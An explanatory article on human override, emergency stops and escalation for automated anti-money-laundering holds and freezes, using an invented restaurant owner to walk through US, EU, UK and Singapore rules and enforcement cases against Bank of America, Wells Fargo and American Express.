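# Human Override and Emergency Stops for Automated Anti-Money-Laundering Decisions

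## What AML systems do automatically, and how they go wrong

Banks and payment firms use anti-money-laundering (AML) controls to look for the proceeds of crime and report them to the authorities. Software does much of this work. It rates new customers, compares names with sanctions lists and searches payments for odd patterns. In some firms it also holds payments or freezes accounts before anyone has looked at them. Some of these decisions are wrong. Human override lets a person reverse an individual decision. An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts the system itself.

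Nobody knows precisely how much money is laundered, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate of 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international framework. According to the paper, banks are expected to know who their customers are and how risky they are, monitor their behaviour, and report anything that looks suspicious. The framework leaves the word "suspicious" vague, so each firm has to turn it into rules and scores that a computer can apply.

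### One customer and one payment

Ana Duarte, an invented customer, opens a restaurant and a business account for it at a US bank. Six months later she sends $28,000 abroad to buy kitchen equipment.

When a customer opens an account, the bank asks for identity records and how the customer plans to use the account. Software turns the answers into a risk profile, such as low, medium or high, which often determines how soon the bank will check the customer's details again.

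Sanctions screening software compares the names in the payment abroad with lists of people and firms the bank must not deal with. The supplier's name resembles a listed one, so the software places a hold, which pauses that one payment until a person or a program decides whether to release it. In the United States, the main lists belong to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) told banks that software flags some payments that have nothing to do with OFAC's targets, and that this is where "human intervention becomes critical". It advised against blocking a payment before talking to OFAC, unless the match is exact or the bank has other evidence. An analyst finds that Duarte's supplier and the listed man live on different continents, and releases the money. If the match had been real, the bank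 would have had to impose a sanctions freeze and report it within ten business days. The money would still have belonged to its owner, but nobody could have moved it without OFAC's authorisation.

Transaction monitoring looks for patterns, often after the money has moved. In the two weeks before the payment, Duarte deposited $9,400, $9,200 and $9,500 in cash. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and launderers split larger sums to stay under that threshold. A restaurant can innocently produce the same pattern after a few good weekends. The system adds up her deposits and raises an alert, a notice that a customer or payment may need review.

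Older systems flag transactions with fixed if-then rules. Newer ones estimate the probability that the bank ought to report a transaction, and raise an alert when the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. In both cases someone picks the cut-off, and a bad choice can go unnoticed. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators agree on how to examine banks, gives an example in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML law). A bank may discover that its filter for split cash deposits reacts only to daily totals above $10,000, and so misses the deposits just below that amount, which the filter is meant to catch.

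An analyst then opens the alert and, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), dismisses it, continues to monitor, or escalates it into a full case, based on the transactions, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the bank's policies and earlier cases. Many alerts are so weak that a firm may let the system dismiss them without anyone reading them, which is called automatic closure. Language models can draft the analyst's reasoning, though Torres and colleagues tested theirs only on synthetic data. Firms have also begun to give AI agents longer sequences of tasks.

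If the activity still looks suspicious after review, the file goes to a person or committee with the authority to submit a suspicious activity report, the confidential report of suspected laundering that a firm sends to the authorities. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FFIEC states that this period starts once the bank has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, not when the software flags a transaction. The bank is not allowed to tell Duarte that it has reported her.

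The system may also restrict the customer. A restriction is any automated limit on her use of money: a hold, a freeze that stops her using the account or the money in it, or the closure of the account. Filing a report does not by itself oblige a US bank to close the account. The bank applies its own standards, and investigators sometimes ask it to keep a suspect's account open.

The table follows US rules except where it names the EU. Apart from the legal deadlines, the timings are rough.

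| Action | What software may do alone | How fast | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a customer's risk | Set the rating and the date of the next check | Minutes | Yes, staff can change the rating |
| Let a payment through | Everything; most payments meet no person | Seconds (ten at most for an EU instant payment) | Seldom, once the payee has the money |
| Hold a payment | Impose the hold | At once | Yes, though the delay has already happened |
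| Impose a sanctions freeze | Stop the money; OFAC advises a human check of the match before blocking | At once, with a report due in ten business days | Only within legal limits |
| Raise an alert | Everything | Seconds to weeks after the payment | Yes, by dismissing it |
| Close an alert unread | Everything, if the firm has set it up so | Seconds | Yes, by reopening it, but the money may have gone |
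| Investigate | Gather evidence and draft a conclusion | Hours to weeks | Yes, until the firm acts on it |
| File a suspicious activity report | Prepare it; a person or committee normally decides | Within 30 or 60 days of finding suspicion | No, the authorities already have it |
| Freeze an account | Impose the freeze | At once | Usually, but not the rent the customer missed |
| Close an account | Start the closure, if the firm has set it up so | Days | Sometimes, by reopening it or opening a new one |

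Letting a payment through is a decision, even if it doesn't look like one. It is one of the hardest to reverse, and faster payments make it harder. Under the EU rules summarised in Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024), the payee must receive the money within ten seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to open the file. The same rules require firms to screen all their payment customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, partly to reduce the effect of false matches on instant payments, according to JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*.

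### Three legal duties, often one piece of software

Duarte's bank may run AML monitoring, sanctions screening and fraud control on the same software and show their alerts in the same queue, but different laws apply to each.

AML monitoring serves a duty to keep records and file reports, which FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) describes as the purpose of the American statute. Regulators judge the process more than the result. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed a sound procedure and decided not to file a report, unless the failure to file was significant or there are signs of bad faith.

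No rule requires a US bank to use sanctions screening software, according to OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*. The bank must not do business with a sanctions target and must block the target's property, whatever the amount. It should not complete a payment until it has finished analysing a possible match.

Fraud control protects customers and the bank from theft. US law gives customers who report an unauthorised electronic transfer the right to have the bank investigate and tell them the outcome.

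These differences determine what an analyst may tell a customer. She must keep a suspicious activity report secret, but she may explain a sanctions match once OFAC has confirmed it. If the customer has made a fraud claim, the bank must answer it. An analyst who mistakes the source of an alert can therefore break the law while trying to help the customer.

### Two directions of error

A system can act against an innocent customer or clear a guilty one. The best-documented cases of action against innocent customers come from fraud control. They are relevant to AML because fraud controls impose the same restrictions.

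Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards during the pandemic, and in the summer of 2020 a surge of cardholders reported transfers they had not made. *Consent Order* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, describes how the bank handled their claims. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. From 28 September 2020, it ran the claims through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank denied it without further investigation and froze the account. It decided claims from more than 100,000 cardholders on the filter's result alone, and in California the result was wrong for tens of thousands of people. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that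 September that finding actual fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". Two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million (CFPB, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*).

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block, which cardholders could lift by proving their identity directly to the bank. The filter kept denying claims until June, but customers could now recover from a mistake more easily. Ease of recovery can matter as much as how often mistakes occur.

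At Wells Fargo, by contrast, employees reviewed the deposit accounts that its fraud software flagged as suspect between 2011 and 2016. When the bank believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but according to the order, employee review came between the filter and the freeze. The bank also froze entire accounts when it could have held a single deposit. The CFPB ordered it to hold only the deposit where that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

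The opposite error, clearing the guilty, leaves much less of a record. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that laundering has no direct victim, so it can stay hidden for longer than card fraud, and that banks hear little back about the reports they file. Banks learn of wrongful freezes when customers call to complain, but launderers don't call about payments that should have been stopped. US law also favors reporting, because it protects banks from civil claims over the reports they file, so they risk little by reporting an innocent customer. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks that publishes standards on financial crime, acknowledges in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that some past filings were "defensive", made without enough confidence that a crime had occurred.

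### Why most holds are wrong

Even an accurate system will mostly stop innocent people's payments if criminals are rare enough. In an invented example, a bank handles 2,000,000 payments a day, of which 50 are illicit. Its system holds 80% of the illicit payments and wrongly holds 0.1% of the rest, so each day it stops 40 illicit payments and about 2,000 legitimate ones.

- Illicit payments held: 80% of 50 = 40
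- Innocent payments held: 0.1% of 1,999,950 = about 2,000
- Share of holds that are right: 40 / (40 + 2,000) = about 2%

The Wolfsberg Group uses the standard terms recall, for the share of truly suspicious cases that the system finds (here 80%), and precision, for the share of its alerts that are right (here 2%). This low precision is in line with practice. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a figure of over 98% for the share of AML alarms that can be false.

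Catching more illicit payments would barely improve precision. If the system caught all 50, precision would rise only to 2.4%. Cutting the share of innocent payments held tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 17%. For half of all holds to be right, the system could wrongly stop only one innocent payment in 50,000. Analysts also have to review the 2,040 holds, which at ten minutes each takes 340 hours, or a full day's work for more than forty people.

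Wrongful holds are concentrated among customers who resemble the pattern a system looks for, such as a restaurant owner with cash takings or a man who shares a name with someone on a watchlist. The average error rate doesn't show this. If the errors fell at random, a customer who made one payment a day would go nearly three years, on average, before a wrongful hold.

### How correcting one error causes the other

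At 2% precision, an analyst who released every hold unread would be right 98% of the time, but all 50 of the day's illicit payments would go through. Careful review also lets some through. If analysts release every innocent payment and misjudge only one illicit payment in ten, four of the 40 that the system caught escape, and the day's misses rise from 10 to 14. Guilty customers also have every reason to ask for a release, and they too will have supporting documents, such as an invoice for kitchen equipment.

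A wrongful release is harder to reverse than a wrongful hold, because the bank can lift a hold the next day, but released money may be out of reach within seconds. Banks asked OFAC to set itself a deadline for deciding whether a reported payment is blocked. OFAC declined in its *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024), reasoning that the risk of releasing blocked property outweighs the benefit of managing customers' expectations. That reasoning is defensible for sanctions but much harder to defend for a benefits card, where the person waiting may have no other money.

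A correction can also affect customers other than the one who prompted it. Suppose the analysts tire of reviewing restaurant alerts, and someone raises the cash threshold for every restaurant. The alerts on Duarte stop, but so do the alerts on a launderer who owns a restaurant. FFIEC expects changes to a monitoring system to generally require approval from the compliance officer or senior management, so an analyst who is allowed to release a payment often can't change the rule that stopped it.

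### Override, kill switch and escalation

In an override, a person reverses or replaces one automated decision. When the analyst releases Duarte's payment, the system still treats everyone else as before.

A kill switch stops a system, or one kind of action it takes, for all cases at once. In the hypothetical bank, switching off automatic holds would release about 2,000 innocent payments a day. It would also let through the 40 illicit ones the system had been catching, unless another process took over.

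Escalation connects individual overrides to an emergency stop. It means passing a case, or a suspected fault in the system, to someone with more authority within a set time. If a faulty rule stops thirty restaurants in one morning, an analyst can override each decision, but the rule keeps running. She may be the first person in the bank to see the fault, but she probably cannot switch anything off. The rule will go on stopping restaurants until her warning reaches someone who can switch it off.

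## Which decisions the law lets a person change

The law requires a person's involvement in some automated decisions and forbids banks from releasing some payments, even if an analyst is certain that the customer is honest. Most of what AML software does falls under neither requirement, and each bank largely writes its own rules for it.

### The decisions EU law reserves for people

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the AML law that will apply directly to firms in every member state from 10 July 2027. Under Article 76(5), a firm may let automated processes make decisions, with or without AI, if it meets three conditions. The software may use only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who its customers are and what they do. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge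 it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. And certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate:

- starting or continuing a business relationship with a customer, or refusing to
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, which is one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm
- increasing or decreasing the checks that the firm applies to a customer

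If Ana Duarte's bank were in Lisbon, a person would have to play some part in opening her account, because the list covers acceptances as well as refusals. A person would also have to play some part in closing the account, or in moving her from medium to high risk if the new rating brought more checks.

The bank could hold her payment to the equipment supplier without anyone reviewing the decision, because she already has an account and so the payment isn't an occasional transaction. The same is true of a freeze, at least at first. A customer who has been locked out for three months could argue that the bank has in effect refused to maintain the relationship, but the regulation sets no point at which a freeze becomes a refusal.

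The list also omits automatic closures, even when the alert concerns a real launderer. The firm must still keep a record of each assessment of a customer's activity, including the information it considered and the result, for five years after the relationship ends, whether or not it reports anything. If an automatic closure counts as an assessment, as seems likely, the firm must be able to show what information the software considered. That record helps anyone who reopens the alert later, but keeping it doesn't require a person to review the alert when the software closes it.

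The list is based more on the legal relationship between bank and customer than on how much harm a decision does. Under it, a person must be involved if the bank adds a few questions to Duarte's next review, but the bank can stop her rent payment without involving anyone.

Duarte's right to an explanation and a challenge is wider because it covers "the decision reached" by the firm, with no reference to the list of decisions a person must approve. On that reading, she could challenge an automated hold even though nobody had to approve it. She would presumably want a person to consider her challenge, but Article 76(5) sets no rule on who decides it or how soon. An answer about a hold on this month's wages could therefore come too late to be of much use.

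The regulation doesn't define "meaningful" either. It is also unclear whether a person must act before each decision takes effect or may correct it afterwards. If a bank's software proposed 3,000 changes of risk rating a day, and five employees spent eight hours each approving them, they would have 48 seconds per customer. Each change would have an employee's name beside it, but 48 seconds seems too short to ensure that a decision about a restaurant's cash takings is accurate.

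When banks pool information about risky customers, the European Union will let them share the output of AI or other algorithms only if the process that produced it had "adequate human oversight". A bank that receives such information must assess it before acting on it. Without these checks, one bank's mistaken score could lead several others to close a customer's accounts.

### What data protection law adds

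Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Two weeks without access to a salary is probably significant enough, but an hour's delay to a small payment probably isn't.

The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, the safeguards are whatever that law provides. Banks will probably cite Article 76(5) as the authorising law. A customer with a frozen account could then obtain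 an explanation and challenge the decision, but might not have an express right to a human reviewer.

Article 22 also protects only natural persons. If Duarte runs her restaurant as a company, the company can't invoke Article 22 when the bank freezes its account. Article 76(5) lets "the customer" get an explanation of the decision and challenge it. Read literally, "the customer" includes companies, although the article is about personal data.

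A bank can't escape Article 22 just by adding an employee who approves whatever the software proposes. The EU's data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned lending, and one company produced the score while another made the decision, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies inside a bank's AML department. But if analysts confirm nearly every freeze the software proposes based on a score, a customer has a decent argument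 that the software made the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the EU's Article 22. Firms may now automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so British banks face much the same argument over whether a quick human approval counts.

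### A right to stop the machine, but not this machine

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring both an override and a kill switch. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk AI system so that the people who oversee it can disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

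These duties will not apply to most AML systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, and monitoring customers for money laundering is not listed. The nearest entry covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It rarely matters whether money laundering counts as fraud here, because the exception only removes systems from the credit entry, which does not cover systems that look for laundering anyway.

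The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, support this. They state that systems provided for in EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. They also exclude the administrative analysis that financial intelligence units, which receive suspicious activity reports, carry out under AML law.

A bank could still bring its software within the Act by using an AML risk score to help decide whether Duarte could have a personal loan, because the score would then be part of a credit assessment, which is a high-risk use. The bank might also break another law, because the European Union prohibits firms from using personal data they process under the AML Regulation for commercial purposes. Some forms of biometric identification are also high-risk, but not software that only confirms that a new customer is who she claims to be.

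In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for systems the Act does cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 76(5) applies whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. It uses the Act's definition of an AI system and also covers other automated processes. A European bank will therefore need human intervention for the listed AML decisions, even though the AI Act doesn't require the supplier of its monitoring software to build in a stop button.

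### When an analyst may not release the money

Three legal limits can stop an analyst from releasing money or from explaining why she can't.

Sanctions decisions are the most rigid, because nobody at a bank can waive the need for a licence. If the owner of the money really is on a US sanctions list, the bank can release it only under a licence from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC issues general licences for whole classes of transactions, such as certain sales of food or medicine, and an analyst may release a payment that meets the terms of one. Otherwise someone has to apply for a specific licence. In the UK, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, part of the Treasury, grants licences on grounds set out in law, such as basic living costs and legal fees.

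An analyst can dismiss a false match before the bank freezes anything, as happened with Duarte's supplier. Correcting the mistake after a freeze is harder and can involve OFAC, the US sanctions agency, which has a separate procedure for people who believe a bank has blocked their money through mistaken identity.

The rules for suspected laundering are different, and they vary between the US and the UK. A US bank that files a suspicious activity report doesn't have to wait for permission before it makes the payment, but it may refuse the payment under its own policies. It must obey a court order or seizure warrant, and its staff can commit a crime if they knowingly help to launder money.

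In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people to deal with money they suspect is criminal, unless they have reported it and obtained consent. A bank that suspects a payment asks the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent. If the NCA doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may treat that as consent. If it refuses, the payment has to wait another 31 days, which a court can extend by months. During that time, an analyst who changes her mind about the customer can't release the payment on her own, but the bank can tell the NCA what it has learned and ask again.

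Parliament relaxed these rules in 2023. A bank that suspects only part of the money in an account may now hold that amount and let the customer use the rest. That should spare some customers the kind of full-account freeze that Wells Fargo imposed in the US.

Under European Union rules that apply from July 2027, a firm must not carry out a transaction that it knows or suspects is linked to crime until it has reported it to the financial intelligence unit and followed any instructions from the unit. If the unit gives no instruction to the contrary within three working days, the firm may proceed after assessing the risks. If the firm can't hold the payment, or if holding it would probably frustrate efforts to pursue whoever benefits, it may pay but must inform the unit immediately afterwards. This exception would probably cover instant payments.

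The last limit is on what a firm may tell the customer. The UK and the US both protect the secrecy of reports. In the UK, an employee of a regulated firm who reveals one commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The European Union's AML Regulation will prohibit more from 2027. Staff may not disclose that the firm is assessing or has assessed a customer's transactions for suspicion, or that it may carry out a laundering analysis, even if the firm never sends a report.

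The secrecy rule in Article 73 is hard to reconcile with the customer's right to an explanation. Article 76(5) makes an exception to that right for suspicious activity reports, but doesn't expressly mention the assessments that come before them. If the Lisbon bank holds Duarte's payment because her cash deposits look deliberately split, an honest explanation would reveal that the bank assessed her transactions, which Article 73 forbids. A bank will probably put secrecy first and say something like "we are carrying out checks". Duarte can hardly challenge that, because she doesn't know that a month of till receipts might clear her.

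An analyst can avoid part of the problem by asking the customer for evidence without giving the reason. This is often the only lawful way to hear an appeal, though it is clumsy. Banks routinely ask customers about their business, and a request for invoices doesn't have to mention laundering.

### Whose suspicion counts

The British rules depend on whether someone suspects something, which is an awkward test for a hold that a computer imposed. The leading case is *Shah v HSBC*.

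Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC's private bank, ordered several transfers in 2006 and 2007. The bank suspected the money was criminal, so it reported the transfers to the authorities and delayed them while it waited for consent, but wouldn't tell Shah why. Shah claimed that word of the suspicion reached the authorities in Zimbabwe, who then seized his assets there. He and his wife sued the bank for more than $300 million.

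The first judge dismissed the case without a trial, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it in 2010. Suspicion under English law only requires a person to think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the money is criminal, even without reasonable grounds. The bank has to prove that it had this suspicion, however, and the Court of Appeal held that a customer could make it do so at trial.

Shah lost at trial in 2012. The judge found that the bank's reporting officer, the person legally responsible for its suspicious activity reports, had genuinely suspected laundering. The officer's own suspicion mattered, not that of the colleagues who had passed him the case. The judge also held that the bank's contract with Shah contained an unwritten term allowing it to refuse a payment while it suspected laundering and had no consent to go ahead.

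The software that holds a payment today may give it a score of 0.93 out of 1. On the reasoning in *Shah*, that score isn't a suspicion, because no person has considered the payment yet. Until someone reads the file, a British bank would struggle to defend the delay under the Proceeds of Crime Act or the unwritten term. It would need some other basis, usually a clause in the account terms that allows it to delay payments for checks. Since 2024, regulations have also let banks delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days, but only where they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the payer. *Shah* depended on what a human officer thought, so it leaves some room for a bank to argue that its software's output should count as its own suspicion. That would be a bold argument, because software can't testify and the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the bank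 suspected.

The duty to report is wider than the duty to stop a payment. In the UK, people in regulated firms can commit an offence by failing to report when they had reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, even if they suspected nothing. Under the same distinction in EU law, a firm must report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, but must hold back a transaction if it knows or suspects it. An unread alert may therefore be enough for a bank to be penalised for not reporting, yet too weak to justify holding a customer's money. A bank that leaves held payments unreviewed for a week risks both failing to report and holding money without justification.

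Before anyone forms a suspicion, an analyst can read the file, conclude that the software was wrong and release the payment. If she suspects laundering herself, she has to tell the reporting officer, and in the UK the payment then needs consent. A quick human review therefore settles which law applies to the money, as well as sparing innocent customers a delay.

### What supervisors expect

A supervisor may expect a person to be involved in a decision even where no statute requires it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines set out what MAS expects of firms, but give customers no right to an explanation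 or a human reviewer.

Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on governance. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that by then, boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, and each institution must have an inventory of its AI that includes who is accountable for each system. Each institution must also be able to assess risks, taking account of how much damage poor performance could do and how much autonomy the system has. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on human oversight, testing and monitoring. A bank could therefore have to record who is accountable for its freezing software a year before it has to show that anyone can properly control it.

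The stricter controls are for uses with a high impact on customers. The Straits Times gives credit decisions and insurance underwriting as examples, and mentions particular concern about AI that may unfairly deny people financial services. An automated account freeze seems to fit that description. Basic policies are enough for drafting emails and summarising meetings.

Firms also remain accountable for AI they buy. The Business Times reports that if an institution can't reduce the risks of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank can follow that advice only if it can run its AML controls without the supplier.

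The consultation draft of November 2025 covered the quality of review in more detail. It expected human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and to include documented interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. It also asked firms for contingency plans for high-risk AI, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025). But the draft didn't count tools that follow only predefined rules as AI. If that exclusion remains, a simple filter like Bank of America's could fall outside the guidelines, even though being locked out affects customers the same way whether a rule or a neural network does it. Article 76(5) is better on this point because it refers to automated processes of any kind.

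MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. Before the guidelines came out, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to mandating an industry framework for controlling agents' actions.

The US has no general federal counterpart to GDPR Article 22. A customer whose payment a bank's software has held can't demand a human decision simply because software made the first one. Bank regulators instead address this through model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misuses one. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked for independent checks that a model works and for people with the competence and influence to challenge it. They also said that a model probably needs revision if users often override its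 output or if their overrides consistently improve the results. In 2021, regulators explained how banks could apply these ideas to AML systems and stressed that the guidance did not have the force of law.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has similar principles for larger banks, in force since May 2024. They cover a bank's models generally, and call for an inventory, independent validation and restrictions on models that perform badly. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

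Model risk rules and individual rights deal with different failures. A bank may test its monitoring system thoroughly yet leave Duarte with nobody to call about her payment, or answer every complaint within the hour without fixing the faulty rule that caused them. Under the American idea of counting reversals, corrections to individual decisions can help reveal a faulty rule, provided that analysts record why they released each payment and someone reads the totals.

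In the table, "analyst" means an employee the bank has authorised to release holds. Where the law leaves the choice to the bank, its policy may require a second signature.

| Action | May an analyst release or change it? | Who must approve | What the customer may be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on a false sanctions match | Yes | Nobody else by law | That a name check delayed the payment |
| Sanctions freeze on a true match | No, unless a general licence covers the payment | OFAC in the US; the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation in the UK | That sanctions law froze the money, and how to apply for a licence |
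| AML hold, and nobody suspects laundering after review | Yes | Nobody else by law | That the bank carried out checks; in the EU from 2027, not that it assessed the payment for laundering |
| Payment the bank has reported, US | Yes, unless sanctions, a court order or knowledge of the crime prevents it | The bank, under its own policy | Nothing that reveals the report |
| Payment awaiting consent, UK | No | The NCA, by consent or by silence for seven working days; after a refusal, the waiting period must end | Nothing that reveals the report and could prejudice an investigation |
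| Payment the firm suspects, EU from 2027 | Not before the firm has reported it | The firm, after assessing the risks, if three working days pass without a contrary instruction | Nothing about the report or the assessment |
| Fraud hold | Usually | The bank, under its own policy | Normally the reason, and the outcome of any fraud claim |
| Refusal or closure of an account, or a change in checks, EU from 2027 | Yes, if she has real authority to change it | A person must intervene meaningfully | An explanation of the decision, but nothing about a suspicious activity report or assessment |
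| Automatic closure of an alert | Yes, by reopening it | Nobody else by law | Normally nothing |

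## Reversing an automated hold or freeze

An analyst can lift a restriction in a few clicks, but whether she gets that far depends on choices the bank made earlier: who is notified of the restriction, what evidence she sees, how much money she can release alone, and how the software handles the same facts the next time they come up.

Suppose Ana Duarte's bank freezes her business account on a Friday evening, and she has to pay her staff on Monday. The bank's monitoring software has linked three cash deposits totaling $28,100 to a $28,000 transfer abroad. A launderer might move cash this way, but so might a restaurant owner who had saved up for an oven.

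### From the freeze to the analyst

The software should create a case when it freezes an account, and any time limit should run from that moment. If the limit starts only when an analyst opens the case, an unopened case will never become overdue. The software must also notify someone on duty who has the authority to lift the freeze. The notice should identify the rule or model that triggered the freeze, the transactions it flagged, and the payments now blocked.

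The order of the review queue should depend partly on which payments are blocked. Sorting cases by risk score helps to find launderers, but it doesn't account for how the restriction affects the customer. Reviewers should handle a freeze that will stop eleven people's wages on Monday before a hold on a $60 transfer with the same risk score.

The analyst then needs evidence that could prove the software wrong. For Duarte, this would include her card takings, the turnover she predicted when she opened the account, the deposits of similar restaurants and the invoice for the kitchen equipment. Neither a score of 0.93 nor a list of the transactions that produced it can prove the software wrong.

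Bank of America's investigators had evidence of this kind before the bank introduced its fraud filter. According to the CFPB, when a benefits cardholder reported a transfer she hadn't made, investigators might compare its location with her home and habits, look at footage from the bank's ATMs, or contact her. Any of those steps could have cleared an honest customer. The bank stopped taking them for claims that met one of the filter's indicators.

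If the file doesn't settle the question, the analyst can ask Duarte for till receipts without telling her why.

### Releasing, keeping or narrowing the restriction

The analyst can lift the freeze or keep it, but narrowing it is often better. She might block large transfers abroad while letting Duarte pay wages, rent and local suppliers. She should also check whether the restriction stops money from coming in. Bank of America refused new benefit payments into frozen card accounts, so those customers lost access to their next payment as well as their balance.

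An even safer design would have the software start with the narrowest restriction that could stop the suspected crime, and let people widen it if they find more evidence. A late review would then do less damage. But a guilty customer may find another way to move the money. A bank can usually tolerate that risk when it suspects fraud or laundering, but not when it may be dealing with a sanctions target, because then it has to block every way of moving the money.

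Lifting the freeze and reporting the customer should be separate decisions. A US analyst who still has doubts can send Duarte's file to the people who decide on suspicious activity reports and, if the bank's policy allows it, still lift the freeze so she can pay her staff. This might be awkward in some case systems. If the analyst can lift a freeze only by closing the whole case as innocent, they have to choose between letting Duarte pay her staff and referring her file.

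Larger releases should usually require a second approval. For example, a bank might let one analyst release up to $10,000 and require two analysts for anything above that. The limit should apply to the total the customer has asked to move in recent days. Otherwise, a launderer could avoid the second approval by splitting $45,000 into five payments of $9,000.

Requiring two people to approve every release would take much more staff time. In the earlier example, analysts spent 340 hours a day reviewing holds, and a second full review of each hold would double that. The requirement could also bias decisions toward keeping holds in place, because a hurried analyst will be tempted to choose the option that needs only one person. A bank could balance this by requiring a second person to approve any freeze that lasts more than a few days.

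A written rule requiring second approval does little if the software lets one person close an alert alone. In 2018, American Express required a second review of every high-confidence alert from its screening system. The system raised such an alert about a cardholder whom the US had just put on its sanctions list, and whose name, date of birth and Venezuelan identity number all matched, but one analyst closed it without a second review (OFAC, 2022). American Express later introduced automated tools to enforce the second review and began notifying its compliance leaders of any high-confidence alert closed without one.

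### Recording the reason and telling the customer

In the American Express case, an analyst working on a different alert also noticed the man's connection to the account on 26 June 2018, about seven weeks after the listing. The next day the company suspended every card on the account. The employee who entered the suspension didn't add a comment saying that it concerned sanctions, so when the account holder phoned a day later to ask what had happened, a customer service agent lifted the suspension.

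The AML team noticed and ordered a new suspension, but staff entered the wrong code. Seven more transactions went through before American Express closed the account on 6 July. The company paid $430,500 to settle 214 apparent violations. It now uses a special code for sanctions suspensions, which nobody can remove unless its sanctions team approves.

The agent's override might have been right for an ordinary fraud suspension. Staff need to see what kind of restriction is in place to tell whether they may lift it.

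The record of a release should also include the reason. An analyst might choose from a short list, such as "the name belongs to someone else", "documents explain the deposits" or "the rule misfired", and add a sentence of explanation. If she can record only "released", nobody can later tell whether the customer produced good invoices or the rule is wrongly stopping restaurants across town.

The legal basis of a restriction determines what the bank may tell the customer. When a British bank delays a payment because it suspects someone has defrauded the payer, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do, according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*. In an AML case, the bank may have to withhold the reason, but it can usually still tell Duarte which payments work, which documents to send and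 when to expect an answer.

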